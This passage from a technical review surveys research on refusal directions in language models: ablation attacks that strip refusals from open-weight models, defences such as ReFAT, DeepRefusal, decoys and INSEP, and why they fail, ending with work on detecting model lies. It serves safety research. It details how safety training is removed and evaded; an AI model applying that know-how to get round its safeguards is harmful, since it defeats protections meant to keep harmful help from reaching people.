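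In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tested more directly whether political and safety refusals can be separated. They steered Qwen3 models away from political refusals and measured the effect on refusals of harmful requests. A judge model counted propaganda and evasion as refusals, not only stock refusal phrases.

| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Harmful-request refusals, before and after |
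|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, standard | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents the two kinds of refusal more distinctly. The result also depended on how they computed the direction. The 80B result comes from the most selective of eight combinations of method and training data. With the other seven, the same model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%. Political and safety refusals can therefore be separated in this model, but a plain difference-in-means did not separate them cleanly.

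## Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A developer who has released a model's weights cannot stop anyone from removing its refusal direction, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFAT, a method that removes the direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It is mainly meant to defend against jailbreak prompts, on the theory that they suppress the refusal direction much as ablation does.

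### Four prompt attacks and one direction

Yu and colleagues tested this theory on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. At each layer, they computed the difference in mean activations between 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests at the last token of the user's turn. They then applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests: suffixes optimised with the model's gradients, rewrites by a second language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and fixed human-written templates.

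For the prompts that succeeded, the researchers computed the average shift that each attack caused:

s = mean activation with the attack − mean activation without it

If an attack works like ablation, the activation shift s should point opposite to the refusal direction. All four attacks shifted activations this way in all three models. The cosine similarity between s and the reversed refusal direction was well above that of a control direction taken from two random groups of the same prompts.

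To test whether this shift makes the attacks succeed, Yu and colleagues reran the successful prompts and restored the suppressed component along the refusal direction, setting it at each layer to its average on the original harmful requests. All four attacks then largely failed. The models could still converse normally. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of ten, Llama's score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07 and Gemma's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. These scores are hard to reconcile with Marshall and colleagues' finding that this component largely controls refusal in the same Llama model, even on harmless requests.

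The restoration test had no random-vector control, but Coalson and Hong (2026) later ran one on a version of Gemma 2 9B in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. An attack that reverses the word order of a request succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the refusal direction lowered this to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 80%.

Yu and colleagues overstate their finding when they call the suppression of this direction a universal mechanism, because the same kind of rewriting attack suppressed harmfulness instead in tests by Chua and colleagues. The results may differ because Chua and colleagues measured refusal on the template tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues measured it at the end of the user's turn, near where harmfulness dominates. The "refusal" direction that Yu and colleagues found may therefore carry much of the model's judgement of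 harm. Consistent with this, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that effective jailbreaks suppress a harmfulness feature in most of the models it covers.

### The training loop

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Running real attacks during training is expensive. One earlier defence that does so needs 2,566 forward passes through the model for each update of the weights. ReFAT uses ablation as a cheap substitute for the attack and repeats the following steps:

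1. Every four training steps, draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and compute a new difference-in-means at each layer.
2. On about half of the harmful requests, remove the component along this direction as the model runs.
3. Train the model to refuse all the harmful requests and to answer the harmless ones, whose activations stay intact.

For a harmful request x with refusal y, and a harmless request x′ with a helpful answer y′, the average loss is

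L = −½ log P(y | x, direction removed) − ½ log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x′)

The first term is large if the model relies on the refusal direction alone, because ablating that direction makes the refusal improbable. Training can reduce this term only if the model learns to refuse using information that remains after ablation. The second term preserves refusals under normal conditions, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything. After training, the model runs without ablation.

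ReFAT updates the direction regularly because training shifts it, as in HARC. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a related defence that recomputes the ablation at every training step. ReFAT removes the direction only in roughly the last three quarters of the layers, which made training more stable. The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 safe requests that sound alarming. Training on these data more than once tended to make the models easier to attack.

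Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation approximates the worst disturbance an attacker could cause. They measured how much the refusal direction and each of 99 random vectors reduced the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But 99 random vectors cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a disturbance found by optimisation could be much worse.

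### Results and failures

The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three safety classifiers. "Refusals only" means training on the same data without removing the direction. The ablation attack in these tests is mean-reset ablation, because setting the component to zero damaged the models' output in early experiments.

| Model | Training | No attack | Ablation attack | Optimised suffixes | Rewriting |
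|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals only | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 41.1% | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals only | 13.5% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 43.4% |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.1% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 28.7% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% |
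| Gemma 7B | Refusals only | 5.1% | 44.2% | 54.7% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 5.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% |

ReFAT cut the ablation attack's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma. The defended Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any attack, so ablation added less than three percentage points. Training on refusals alone barely helped Llama against ablation, which suggests that the protection came from removing the direction during training.

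A model trained under ablation should resist ablation. The results on suffix and rewriting attacks are better evidence for the underlying theory, because ReFAT cut the success of these attacks by more than half in every model even though the training data contained no such prompts.

The side effects were small. MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.26 and MMLU by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered 88.4% of the safe but alarming XSTest questions, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates changed by half a point or less. ReFAT needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes, which compute gradients. Latent adversarial training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes per update.

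With its refusal direction ablated, the original Llama often opened with a friendly remark and went on to give harmful instructions. The defended Llama, under the same ablation, opened in a similar tone but then declined and explained why, so its refusals did not depend on a stock opening phrase.

Some optimised suffixes still defeated the defence. One made the defended Llama give a harmful reply in Italian, and another drew a harmful reply in slangy English. Yu and colleagues note that these contexts are very different from the harmless instructions used to compute their refusal directions, and they recommend a more varied contrast set. They give only examples, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks were of this kind.

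Later researchers have struggled to confirm these results. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *INSEP* that ReFAT gave Qwen2.5 7B little protection.

### Removing the direction at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called DeepRefusal. It uses a single direction, selected from the original model with Arditi and colleagues' procedure and kept fixed throughout training. DeepRefusal removes this direction at random places in the model, so the model must learn to rebuild its refusal from what remains. It selects each layer with probability p, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. On average, it therefore removes the direction at p² of all layer and token combinations,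 or a quarter of them when p = 0.5.

DeepRefusal also trains the model on replies that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This prepares the model for *prefilling*, an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

The choice of p matters a lot. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with the refusal rate measured on safe requests that sound harmful.

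| p | Positions with the direction removed | Ablation attack success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Almost all of the protection comes from raising p from 0.3 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the model refuses many more safe requests and gains little extra protection. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5, and the ablation attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time in their main experiment. The defended Llama's MMLU score barely changed, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger loss than Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT.

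DeepRefusal also worked on harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. In Llama 3 8B, it cut the share that received harmful answers from 20–29% to less than 1% in each language. This is an easier test than the one ReFAT failed, because nobody had optimised these requests against the model. With the same defence, Mistral 7B still gave harmful answers to 73.5% of requests disguised as code.

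Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and the ablation attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. When they used a separate fixed direction for each layer instead, the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the usual addition and ablation tests. ReFAT does not run these tests during training, so it may sometimes remove a direction that has little effect on refusal.

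However, this comparison is only weak evidence against ReFAT, because something other than the choice of direction may have gone wrong. Prefilling also succeeded against the recomputing variant 76.2% of the time, even though training on harmful openings alone had reduced this rate to 3.0%.

### Latent adversarial training

ReFAT and DeepRefusal disturb the activations along a direction that researchers have already identified. Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging disturbance instead. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, training looks for weights that minimise

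the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of Loss(h + δ)

The inner search finds the vector δ, of length at most ε, that most increases the model's loss. The outer step then changes the weights so that the model behaves well despite δ. *Embedding-space adversarial training* applies the same method to the vectors that enter the first layer.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this kind of noise to spread refusal over many directions. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one with embedding-space training, and one with latent adversarial training at layer 4. For each, they subtracted the activations of 100 harmless requests from those of 100 harmful ones. They then applied singular value decomposition, which breaks the differences into perpendicular components ordered by how much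 of the variance each explains. Finally, they removed each model's own refusal direction and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

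Latent adversarial training unexpectedly concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests, with two components accounting for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. The model trained this way was also the least likely of the three to refuse after ablation. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a concentrated representation is easier to capture with a single vector, and therefore easier to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings spreads refusal over more dimensions and weakens the ablation attack.

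The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Most of the added concentration is in the second component, which rose from 5% to 20%, but the attack removes only one direction. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is also only about 1.4 standard errors, so latent adversarial training may not have made the model more vulnerable than the ordinary one. The advantage of embedding-space training is much clearer.

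Other tests of latent adversarial training give different results, partly because they use a later version that chooses disturbances to bring out harmful replies. In Coalson and Hong's tests, the training cut the success rate of ablating the difference-in-means direction from 66.5% to 7.0% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 92.0% to 51.5% in Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong counted harmful answers, while Abbas and colleagues counted refusals.

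### Attacking the defended model with its own direction

Training changes the activations, so a direction extracted from the original model may miss the signal that the defended model uses to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's two components add up to more than 3. In the original model, harmful requests average (4, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). Removing it from an average harmful request leaves (0, 0), and the model answers.

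Suppose that after training, activations average (3, 4) on harmful requests and still average (0, 0) on harmless ones. Removing the old direction, (1, 0), from the harmful average leaves (0, 4), and the model still refuses. But recomputing the difference in means on the defended model gives a new direction, (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), and the model answers again. Anyone with the defended weights can compute the new direction, so a test that uses only the old one can greatly overstate the protection.

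The table shows how often the ablation attack succeeded in Xie and colleagues' results, with a direction from the original model and with one from the defended model. Circuit Breakers is the earlier defence that suppresses harmful activations.

| Model | Defence | Original model's direction | Defended model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Circuit Breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |
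| Llama 3 8B | DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit Breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal seems to protect Llama 2 7B completely against attacks that use the original model's refusal direction, but attacks that use the trained model's own direction succeed more than a third of the time. Abbas and colleagues found a similar effect. Their latent-trained model refused 25.8% of harmful requests after they removed the ordinary model's direction and 16.9% after they removed its own. Yu and colleagues do not specify which model's direction they used to attack ReFAT, so the low success rates of their attacks are hard to interpret.

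Removing the original model's refusal direction sometimes weakens a defended model more than removing the direction extracted from the defended model itself. Llama 3 8B trained with Circuit Breakers withstood the removal of its own direction but not of the original model's. The embedding-trained Llama 2 refused 38.1% of requests without its own direction and only 24.0% without the original model's. In such cases, training may have made the direction harder to extract while the model still depends on it. Tests of a defence should therefore use both directions, and the higher attack success rate is the better measure of its weakness.

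The success of ablation also depends on how the direction is extracted. When Coalson and Hong retested DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded 16.0% of the time with a difference-in-means direction and 37.5% with one found by gradient descent. Both figures are far above the 0.2% that Xie and colleagues report for the same model. On Llama 2 7B, the retest rates were lower than Xie and colleagues' 36.9%, at 1.0% and 2.5%.

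## Hiding or spreading the signal, and a comparison of seven defences

ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave the refusal direction easy to find and train the model to refuse without it. Other defences try to stop attackers from finding the direction, so that they cannot remove it. Some change how the model refuses or add misleading signals to its activations. Another trains the model until harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would compute.

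### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short stock refusals concentrate the signal in one direction, so in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* they trained models to refuse at greater length. They had GPT-4o write replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains why. For example, the reply to a question about how to spoof email addresses for phishing first explains what spoofing is. The training data also included 5,711 everyday instructions with helpful answers.

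The researchers then extracted a new direction from each trained model and ablated it. They chose the direction that removed the most refusals among the candidates that left at least 70% of replies coherent. The last two columns of the table are for the models trained on extended refusals.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, ordinary model | Refusals after ablation, extended refusals | Coherent replies after ablation | MMLU before and after ablation |
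|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The ordinary models stayed fully coherent after ablation and lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret the greater damage to the defended models as a sign that refusal has become entangled with those models' general abilities. If so, removing refusals would also make the model less useful to an attacker. However, some of the replies counted as refusals may be gibberish, because a judge model scored replies as safe or unsafe and gibberish is usually safe. For Llama, this could account for up to about 11 of the 92.7 points.

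The paper's explanation is that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions. Ablation reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B, but by only 13% in the version trained on extended refusals, so the removed direction accounted for less of the difference in that version. Alternatively, the extraction may have missed the relevant direction. An extended refusal opens with an informative overview, much like an ordinary answer, so the activations just before the reply may carry little sign that a refusal is coming. The main comparison is also with models that received no extra training, so it does not separate the effect of the longer format from the effect of training on thousands of additional refusals.

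### Aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides the signal by editing the weights directly, a method called AMRA. Some weight matrices write updates to the residual stream, and others read from it. AMRA changes the writing matrices so that they record the refusal signal along a random vector, the alias. With a single refusal direction u and alias a, an update y becomes

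y′ = y − (u·y)u + (u·y)a

The first two terms perform directional ablation, and the third adds the removed amount back along the direction a. AMRA then adjusts the matrices in later layers that read from the residual stream, so that their outputs stay close to the original model's.

An alias is still a direction, so extraction can in principle find it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) simply rotated the refusal signal of Llama 3 8B into a new direction. An attacker who repeated the extraction on the edited model still succeeded 68% of the time. AMRA may do better because its random aliases disperse the signal, but this also adds noise to the model's other computations.

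Truong extracted the direction again from each defended model and measured a refusal score, where higher values mean a stronger tendency to refuse. After ablation, Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without AMRA and 7.8 with it, while Gemma 2 9B scored −16.0 without it and −1.3 with it. The Llama result is a weak test, because the undefended model's score remained well above zero after ablation. In Gemma, the attack still partly succeeded, and the defence reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 34% before any attack. Truong also stresses that AMRA is useful only before the first release of a model's weights, since anyone with the original weights can attack those instead. This limit applies to every defence in this section.

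### Decoys

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger false one. Their method, DDO, repurposes one neuron that has little effect on the model in each of several layers. If a is the component of the neuron's input along the refusal direction, the neuron adds

s · βa² · σ(βa) · v

to the residual stream. Here v is a decoy direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, s and β are positive constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output stays small when a is negative and grows roughly with its square when a is positive. Harmful requests therefore get a much larger push along v than harmless ones, and the difference-in-means points mostly along v.

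Suppose activations on harmful requests average (1, 40) after an early layer, where the first number is the refusal component and the second is the decoy component. A later layer adds 3 to the refusal component, giving (4, 40). Activations on harmless requests average (0, 0) at both layers. An attacker who extracts and removes a separate direction at each layer removes both components at the early layer, leaving (0, 0). If the later layer still adds its 3, the activation becomes (3, 0). But the direction extracted at that layer, from the original average of (4, 40), is about (0.10, 0.995). Removing it leaves (2.97, −0.30), so nearly all of the new refusal signal remains.

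The DDO paper proves an upper limit on the cosine between the extracted direction and the refusal direction. In the simplest case, the decoy contributes a difference of size D between harmful and harmless requests, everything else contributes a difference of size q, and the cosine is at most q/(D − q). For the later layer in the example, the limit is 4/36, or about 0.11, and the actual cosine is 0.10.

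Random decoys lowered the attack success rate in Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. The researchers therefore simulated the attack while optimising the decoys, favouring those that left the model's output unchanged when the attack ran. This lowered the rate to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% in all six model families they tested. The full procedure takes about two minutes on one GPU.

The protection is much weaker against an attacker who extracts and removes directions repeatedly. Over eight rounds on Llama 3 8B, the attack's highest success rate was 65% against a version of DDO with several decoys, 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT and 75% against Circuit Breakers. Adding decoys does not solve the problem, because splitting a fixed amount of disturbance among more directions weakens each decoy. In a separate test, increasing the decoy neurons per layer from one to four raised the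 success rate from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed sixteen.

### INSEP: bringing harmful and harmless activations together

Brugere and colleagues try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Their method, INSEP, trains a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-in-means direction. At each layer, training reduces the ratio

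d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average components of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₀ are the variances of those components. This is separability in squared form. If the averages are 4 and −1 and both variances are 1, d is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.5. Shrinking all the activations would not help, because the squared gap and the variances would shrink by the same factor.

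INSEP recomputes the direction at every training step, as an attacker with the latest weights would. By default, it works on the layer where d is highest, because extraction would work best there.

#### Choosing the most separable requests

The ratio could be low on a random batch even if some kinds of harmful request remain easy to separate from harmless ones. INSEP therefore draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at each step and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.

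With so few requests, some direction will always separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones perfectly, so the method fixes an axis first. It rescales the activations to even out their spread, then picks the axis along which harmful requests lie furthest from the harmless average. Each request then has one coordinate, its position along that axis.

There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from 128. But the best set is always a run of requests with neighbouring coordinates, because swapping one of them for a more distant request increases the spread faster than the gap. Each group has 65 possible runs, which leaves 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to compare. Comparing them all takes far less computation than running the model once.

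#### Preserving refusals and ordinary answers

Methods for *linear concept erasure* go further than INSEP and change activations so that no linear classifier can detect a given property. Brugere and colleagues argue that erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests would erase refusal too. A model has to tell the two apart to refuse one and answer the other. Directional ablation is a simple form of erasure, and it stops refusals for this reason.

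INSEP therefore adds three terms that preserve the model's behaviour. With its default weights, the total loss is

L = 4d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P

- d/d₀ is the separability ratio divided by its value before training.
- R is low if the model still gives its original refusals to harmful requests.
- C is low if it still gives its original answers to harmless requests.
- P is low if it still refuses under prefilling with an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is".

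The model generates the target replies itself before training. The researchers leave out harmless requests that it wrongly refused and harmful ones that it answered, so training does not reinforce those mistakes. The separability term forces the model to base its refusals on information that the difference-in-means no longer captures.

Measurements on Llama 3.2 1B fit this account. Before training, a random harmful request had a higher component along the extracted direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. But the best linear classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because small differences remained along directions with very little spread. Removing the classifier's direction gave a harm score of only 0.036 out of 1, compared with 0.395 in the undefended model. Dang and Ngo had likewise found that the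 direction that best separates requests is a poor one to remove.

Retraining Qwen2.5 7B without some parts of the method shows how much each contributes. Under plain ablation, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.801. Training with the behaviour terms alone lowered it to 0.430, and adding the separability term with randomly chosen requests lowered it to 0.110. The full method lowered it to 0.052. The extra refusal training accounts for about half of the improvement, and reducing separability accounts for most of the rest.

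### Seven defences under five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences: ReFAT, ART, AMRA, Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training and Booster, which aims to stop harmful fine-tuning. They applied each to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

ART comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Like ReFAT, it simulates ablation during training. ReFAT trains the ablated model to write a refusal, whereas ART trains it to make harmful replies less likely, without specifying what it should write instead. A separate loss term preserves refusals in the intact model. In its first tests, ART lowered the ablation attack's success rate from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were demanding because they counted a request as answered if any of many versions of the attack succeeded. With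 ART, Gemma also refused 11% of everyday instructions, up from none.

Four of the five attacks in the comparison edit the weights:

- plain ablation;
- the affine method that Marshall and colleagues introduced;
- the removal of several directions fitted to different clusters of harmful requests;
- an automated search for the most effective edit.

The fifth attack is prefilling. The researchers repeated training with three random seeds and, for the first three attacks, extracted directions from three samples of requests. A classifier scored the replies to harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

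The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. *Coherence* is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and *directness* is the share that try to answer the question. The next column shows the share of harmless requests the model did not refuse.

| Defence | Harm, plain ablation | Harm, average of five attacks | Coherence | Directness | Harmless requests not refused | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
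| None | 0.801 | 0.504 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.471 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.351 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.382 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.355 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.919 | 0.517 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.797 | 0.517 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.538 | 0.527 | 0.670 | 0.416 |
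| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.696 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.291 |

#### Low harm from broken models

AMRA had the lowest average harm score in the table over the five attacks, and under plain ablation it scored 0.041, slightly below INSEP's 0.052. But only about half of its replies were coherent, and it refused a third of harmless requests. When asked for steps to make a replica document for a prank, one AMRA model announced a document and then repeated a heading, "Document Number 001", in garbled form. Gibberish scores low on harm because it gives no useful help with any request, harmful or harmless.

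The composite score is meant to prevent such a model from ranking first:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, harmless requests not refused) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

The middle factor takes the lowest of the three values, so fluent text cannot make up for constant refusals. AMRA lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 78.2% to 66.3%, which makes the last factor 0.848 and AMRA's score about 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848, or 0.42. The undefended model scores higher, at 0.47.

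AMRA's result may be due more to its settings, which Truong had tuned for other models, than to the method. The composite score also varied widely between random seeds. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA's best score rose to 0.743, with a coherence of 0.881.

Other defences achieved low harm scores in similar ways. Latent adversarial training reduced the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless requests. ART often made the same model give evasive replies, such as saying it did not understand the question. This is consistent with ART's objective, which discourages harmful replies without training the ablated model to refuse. When the researchers followed up 163 of these evasive replies by telling the model to continue or repeating the request, it never gave a harmful answer.

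The composite score still depends on choices that other researchers might make differently. The table below gives its average over the eight models, first with harm averaged over the five attacks and then with harm from the most successful attack. AMRA's averages cover only seven models because the method did not fit Phi-4's architecture.

| Defence | Average harm | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
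| Circuit Breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP leads by a wide margin on both measures, but the order of the others changes. Ranking by worst attack instead of average harm moves AMRA from last to third and latent adversarial training from fourth to last. The worst-attack ranking is more relevant to models with public weights, since an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result.

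### Three different results for ReFAT

ReFAT did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper, where it cut the success of the ablation attack by more than three quarters in all three models. Muhamed and colleagues also retested it and got mixed results. In the table, the first two studies report the share of requests answered, and the third reports the average harm score.

| Study | Model | Undefended, after ablation | ReFAT, after ablation |
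|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 57.6% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 4.4% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 8.4% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 0.720 | 0.588 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.734 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0.097 | 0.819 |

Brugere and colleagues found that ReFAT made five of the eight models more harmful under plain ablation, with the largest increase in Phi-4. It also raised the harm from prefilling in Qwen2.5 7B from 0.101 to 0.528. Both results are surprising for a method that trains models to keep refusing, and they could reflect a real weakness in ReFAT or a problem in the reimplementation.

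The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its description and used different training data. Of their eight models, only Mistral 7B also appears in Yu and colleagues' ReFAT paper, perhaps in a different version. Brugere and colleagues used the same published settings for every model, scored harm with a different classifier and chose the most effective layer for each attack. Yu and colleagues had used mean-reset ablation and averaged three classifiers.

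Poor settings are unlikely to fully explain ReFAT's result on Qwen2.5 7B. The best of 100 ReFAT settings had a composite score of 0.398, below the undefended model's 0.503 in the same test. But the search used only two of the five attacks, so it may have missed settings that work better against the other three.

Muhamed and colleagues' result for Llama 3 8B comes from a publicly released model trained with ReFAT. It confirms that the method can resist ablation, but the model fully answered only 60% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 95% for the original. Yu and colleagues had found almost no change. An automated search for weight edits also succeeded against the ReFAT model 85% of the time, nearly as often as against the undefended model.

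### Limits of the comparison

The researchers who ran the comparison also designed INSEP, the composite score and the tests. They trained INSEP against prefilling, one of the five attacks, while most of its competitors had no such training. Leaving out prefilling changes little: INSEP's average composite score becomes 0.789, and the next best, ART, scores 0.540. Tuning helped the competitors more, but the best of them on Qwen2.5 7B, Circuit Breakers, reached 0.763, below INSEP's default score of 0.864. The comparison omits DDO, which appeared after the experiments had finished.

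The attacks extracted directions using prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, so most of the results do not show how INSEP would handle an attacker with different prompts. In one check on Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers used a separate collection of harmful questions, and the harm score was 0.033 with INSEP, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one extraction method.

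INSEP reduces separability only at the final token of the prompt. When the attacker used the token before it, harm in Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.039 to 0.128. An attacker who searched over layers and the last five tokens reached 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

None of the seven defences offered much protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples. After 100 steps, harm in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence.

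Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test INSEP against an attack that uses gradient search to optimise a new direction on the defended model. This is the most important missing test, because INSEP weakens extraction methods that compare average activations, and gradient search does not rely on those averages. Gradient search was also the stronger attack in Coalson and Hong's retest of DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B. INSEP's low harm scores may therefore overstate its protection.

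## Deception: a property that is easier to read than to control

Researchers can usually recognise a refusal from its wording, but not a lie. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. A contrast set for deception must therefore account for what the model knows. Researchers have built such sets in several ways, and they disagree about whether the resulting directions control lying.

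### Building a contrast set for lies

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of lying from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A false answer that the model does not believe to be false is a hallucination.

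Comparing true answers with false ones does not separate lying from being wrong. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) controls for this with two GPT-2 models. The first learned to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The second learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the activations' structure lay outside their eight largest components. In the small GPT-2, the figure was 0.165 when the first model lied, 0.076 when it was honest and 0.077 for the second model. This suggests that lying affects the activations in a way that being wrong alone does not, although part of the gap may be due to the trigger word, which appeared only in the lying prompts.

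The easiest way to collect lies from a language model is to instruct it to lie. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts for *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025). One pair consists of a request for a description of France's capital that names Berlin and a request for a factual description. The instructions differ as well as the truth of the replies, so the extracted direction may represent a request for falsehood.

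Role play has a similar problem. Nyoma's role-play lies all used the same template about a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history, but it may have detected the template. In a harder test, Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, in a different model family. The average AUROC was 0.82, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, and guessing gives 0.5.

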